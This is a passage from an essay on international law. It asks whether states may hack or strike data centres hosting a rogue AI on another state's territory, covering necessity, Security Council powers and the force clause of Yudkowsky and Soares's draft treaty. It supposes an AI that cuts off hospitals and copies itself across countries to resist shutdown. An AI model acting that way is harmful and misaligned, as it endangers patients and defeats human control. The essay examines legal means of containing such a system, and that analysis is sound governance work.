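- The threatened interest must be essential. Hospitals and the power supply qualify on any view. The *Tallinn Manual* experts thought the plea most clearly applies when an operation against critical infrastructure could severely harm security, the economy, public health, safety or the environment.
- The peril must be grave and imminent, and the victim must establish it objectively. Some uncertainty is acceptable if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly shows the danger. A bare possibility is not enough.
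- The act must be the only way to protect the interest. A lawful alternative rules out the plea even if it is more expensive or less convenient, and so does help available from other states or international organisations.
- The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the host, or of the international community as a whole.
- The victim must not have contributed substantially to the situation, and the obligation it breaks must not itself exclude the plea.

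The victim is not the sole judge of whether it has met these conditions. In the Danube case, Hungary pleaded necessity to justify abandoning the dams, saying that they endangered its environment and Budapest's drinking water. The Court accepted that the plea exists in customary law and that the environment can be an essential interest. But it rejected Hungary's plea because the danger was uncertain, Hungary had other ways of dealing with it, and Hungary had helped cause the situation.

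Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, the victim state must resume complying with the rule it broke as soon as the danger passes, and Article 27 leaves open whether it must pay for the damage. If a hack justified by necessity wipes out a local bank's records, the host state can still ask the victim state to compensate the bank.

### Testing the plea on a host that lacks the means

Suppose the host agrees that the AI must stop. Its engineers can't tell which servers to shut down, and the foreign firm that runs the building isn't responding. The host won't shut down the whole building, because the tax office and two hospitals depend on it. It also refuses to let foreign soldiers in, because its neighbour's troops stayed for nine years the last time. The victim's cyber agency has found the AI's servers and can disconnect them remotely.

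The victim meets the first two conditions if patients are dying. The "only way" condition is much harder to meet. A court would ask whether the victim had offered to send civilian engineers, whether it had asked the operator's home government to order a shutdown, whether its own hospitals could have blocked the traffic, and whether the host had refused to allow the hack. If the host agrees to remote disconnection, the victim has consent and doesn't need the plea.

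If the victim has tried all this and the AI's servers are separate from the hospitals' servers, its plea is fairly good, because disconnecting two racks for a few days would barely affect the host's essential interests. The plea fails if the hack would take down the host's hospitals, because a country may not protect its patients by seriously endangering another country's patients. The plea is also weaker if the AI has copies in several other countries, since disconnecting two racks may then protect nobody.

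A state that contributed to the danger may be unable to plead necessity, and this condition could exclude some likely victims. If the AI began as the victim's own military software, the victim can hardly plead necessity for an emergency it created. If a private company in the victim state built the AI, the host would have to show that the government's own conduct, such as lifting a safety rule, contributed substantially to the danger. Old software on the hospitals' computers would probably count as only an incidental contribution.

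### Whether necessity could ever excuse a missile

Vidmar and Arimatsu would both extend the plea of necessity to some uses of force. They accept the International Court of Justice's view that self-defence is available only against attacks by states, and they rely on necessity for other attacks. Both cite the burning of the *Caroline* in 1837, which the International Law Commission also classified as an instance of necessity, though it added that the law on force was quite different then.

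Vidmar distinguishes a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which leaves it unlawful but may spare the person who did it. In an example he borrows from the lawyer Vaughan Lowe, a legal system can let ambulance drivers speed, or it can keep the speed limit for everyone and decline to prosecute a driver carrying a patient. Lowe worries that permission weakens the speed limit. Vidmar would therefore always call force on an unable host's territory unlawful, and consider afterwards whether the danger excused it.

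This excuse is attractive because the host keeps its legal right not to be bombed and the victim must explain its actions. But if the ban on force is a peremptory norm, Article 26 rules out the excuse for a missile strike, as it would rule out Tsagourias's use of Article 21. Vidmar's essay does not address Article 26.

Arimatsu points out that the Commission's list of accepted peremptory norms includes aggression but not every use of force. In 1980 the Commission considered whether necessity might cover limited incursions that fell short of aggression, including action to "eliminate or neutralize a source of troubles" that might spread across a border, a phrase that could describe a rogue AI. She also cites scholars who think the ban on force as a whole cannot be peremptory, because states may lawfully depart from it in self-defence.

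The usual answer is that self-defence is part of the ban on force, not a departure from it. Arimatsu concedes that most experts regard the ban as peremptory, and that it is "hugely problematic" to argue that necessity survived the Charter as a ground for force. State practice also counts against her argument, because governments that use force abroad almost always claim self-defence, even when necessity would fit the facts better. Belgium did mention necessity when it sent troops to the Congo in 1960 and again when it defended NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999.

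The *Tallinn Manual* experts disagreed about whether a plea of necessity can justify force. Some thought that only self-defence could permit force in response to a cyber operation. Others worried that a state would then have no adequate answer to an operation serious enough to be a use of force but not an armed attack. Stroppa found that France was the only government to have taken an explicit position, and France says that measures taken under the plea must be peaceful.

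Even if Arimatsu is right about Article 26, the plea would rarely justify a missile strike. She expects cases to be exceedingly rare and names Afghanistan in 2001 as one possibility. A state that can locate a building precisely enough to bomb it can usually find a way to disconnect it. The exception is a case where the host state does not control the building, no operator can be reached and the victim cannot cut any network link from outside, but an AI in that position would have difficulty attacking anyone.

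In *Unable or Unwilling*, Ruys (2019) argues that the law already lets states override the rights of a blameless state in cases of necessity and distress, so he sees no basic conflict between the law of state responsibility and self-defence on such a state's territory. He is right that a host's innocence doesn't settle the matter. But the law allows a plea of necessity only under conditions that protect the host's essential interests, and the unwilling-or-unable test contains no such condition. Ruys also warns of a "slippery slope", because other states can later use a precedent to justify force against the state that created it.

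### What the Security Council could do

The Security Council can authorize force that the victim state may not use alone. Article 39 of the Charter lets the Council act on any "threat to the peace", and it has never limited that phrase to states or to violence. Arimatsu notes that it has often applied the phrase to civil wars whose effects crossed borders, and the *Tallinn Manual* adds terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In September 2014 the Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security. A virus has no intentions or legal personality, so the Council could also call an AI a threat to the peace without deciding whether software can attack anyone.

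Under Article 40 of the UN Charter, the Security Council could call on the host to take provisional steps, such as cutting the data center's network, while the Council considered the evidence. It could order such a cut under Article 41, which lists the interruption of telegraph, radio and "other means of communication" among its examples, and keep military action under Article 42 in reserve. An able and willing host could carry out the order itself.

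Article 41 may be the most useful of these powers against an AI with copies in many places. Members must carry out the Council's decisions, so one resolution could require every government to make its cloud companies suspend the same accounts and refuse new ones, while a victim acting alone can reach one data center at a time. The Council imposed a comparable duty in Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires all states to adopt laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors.

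The veto limits what the Security Council can do, even when the data center is outside a permanent member's territory. The United States might object to an order about a building in Brazil or Kenya because an American company runs it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, as China and Russia did over Iran's attacks in March 2026. Abstention is probably more likely with a rogue AI than in most disputes, since the AI is nobody's ally and might attack any of the five permanent members next. That reasoning would not hold if one of them suspected that the "rogue" AI was a rival's weapon, or that the resolution was a way to get inspectors into its data centers.

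After a veto in the Security Council, the General Assembly can meet and recommend that its members act. A recommendation would give the victim political support, but most lawyers doubt that it could make a strike on an unwilling host lawful. Vidmar observes that arguments for acting after the Council fails are another version of the unwilling-or-unable doctrine, with the Council rather than the host as the party that is unwilling or unable to act. His example is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which the Council never authorized. Antonio Cassese considered that bombing morally justified but plainly illegal, and a government that struck a data center after a veto could expect a similar judgment at best.

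### Yudkowsky's proposal and the draft treaty

States could also agree in advance to allow force. The best-known proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement and even at some risk of war. By "rogue" he meant a data center whose owners defied the halt, not one running an AI that nobody controlled. He later stressed that he meant force by states under an international agreement, not violence by individuals.

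In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with a draft treaty online. The treaty would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, and Article XII, "Protective Actions", sets out when its parties may use force to enforce the ban.

- **Trigger.** A party needs credible evidence that a state or other actor is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or imminently intends to. The target may be a non-party.
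- **Earlier steps.** Force is a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- **Permitted action.** Parties may sabotage AI development by hacking, seize clusters of chips, and use military force to disable or destroy AI hardware.
- **Limits.** The action must be necessary and proportionate. It may not serve to annex territory, change a regime or take resources. Parties must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
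- **Publicity and ending.** The acting party must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. It must end the action if the treaty's agency certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, if the hardware has been verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or if it decides for itself that the threat has abated.
- **Review.** The treaty's Executive Council examines each action and can refer an unjustified one for further measures. Other parties agree not to treat a compliant action as aggression or to retaliate.

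The clause has more safeguards than the unwilling-or-unable test, which requires no public statement of aims and no review except by the Security Council. Its main weakness is that a single party can decide to bomb before any review. The words "subject to mission requirements" also weaken the protection of civilians, because an army can nearly always say that its mission required the harm.

It fits a rogue AI badly. The AI that shuts down hospitals in the opening scenario may be far from superintelligent, and its host is not developing or deploying anything. A lawyer could argue that a very capable AI is itself an "other actor" that deploys a superintelligence when it copies itself to new machines, but the drafters evidently had in mind companies and governments that build one on purpose.

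### Whether such a clause could bind a non-party or override the Charter

A treaty can't impose obligations on a state that hasn't agreed to them, a rule codified in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A state that didn't join the draft treaty would keep the full protection of Article 2(4) of the Charter, so a strike on its territory would need a justification outside that treaty.

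*Article XII* cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 as its legal basis for force and says that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. If that were correct, states would already have this right and the clause would only record it. But most governments accept force only against an imminent attack, and a company training a model has not committed itself to attacking anyone. A group of states can agree on a broader reading of Article 51 among themselves, but their agreement cannot change what the Charter means for members that refuse it.

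Readers of the 2023 essay made the same objection in practical terms. One argued that no existing treaty sanctions force against a non-signatory that has not attacked first, and that the approach to nuclear weapons was more restrained. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no clause on bombing reactors. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Supporters of the draft treaty can reply that one superintelligence, unlike a country's first nuclear bomb, could kill everyone, including the non-party's own people. If that premise is accepted, it is a powerful reason to change the law or break it, but it does not show that the strike would be lawful.

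The clause can be read as advance consent among the parties, and states have made such agreements before. Under its Constitutive Act of 2000, the African Union may intervene in a member state in response to genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In a 1960 treaty, Greece, Turkey and the United Kingdom each reserved a right to take action to restore Cyprus's constitutional order. Turkey relied on this right when it invaded in 1974, but Cyprus has always denied that the treaty permitted force.

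Two rules are obstacles to consenting by treaty to future force. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, Charter obligations prevail over any conflicting treaty, and a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Defenders of advance consent say that neither rule applies, because force that a state has agreed to isn't force against it. This argument is convincing when a government invites troops in, but less so when the current government wants them to leave and the only consent is a clause that its predecessors signed fifteen years earlier. The African Union's form of advance consent is easier to defend than *Article XII*, because the Union's Assembly must decide before anyone acts. Even so, Article 53 of the Charter appears to require the Security Council's authorization for enforcement by regional bodies.

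A treaty on rogue AI could avoid most of these difficulties by authorizing remote disconnection instead of missile strikes. Parties could agree that if an AI on their territory is attacking another party and their own authorities have not cut it off within, say, two hours of a verified warning, an international team may disconnect the servers remotely. A host that lacked the means to do this itself would get help it had already approved. The parties could also require their own companies to disconnect such an AI at any site the companies operate, including sites in countries that never signed. With that requirement, a small group of states could reach a large share of the world's data centers if the group included the United States and China.
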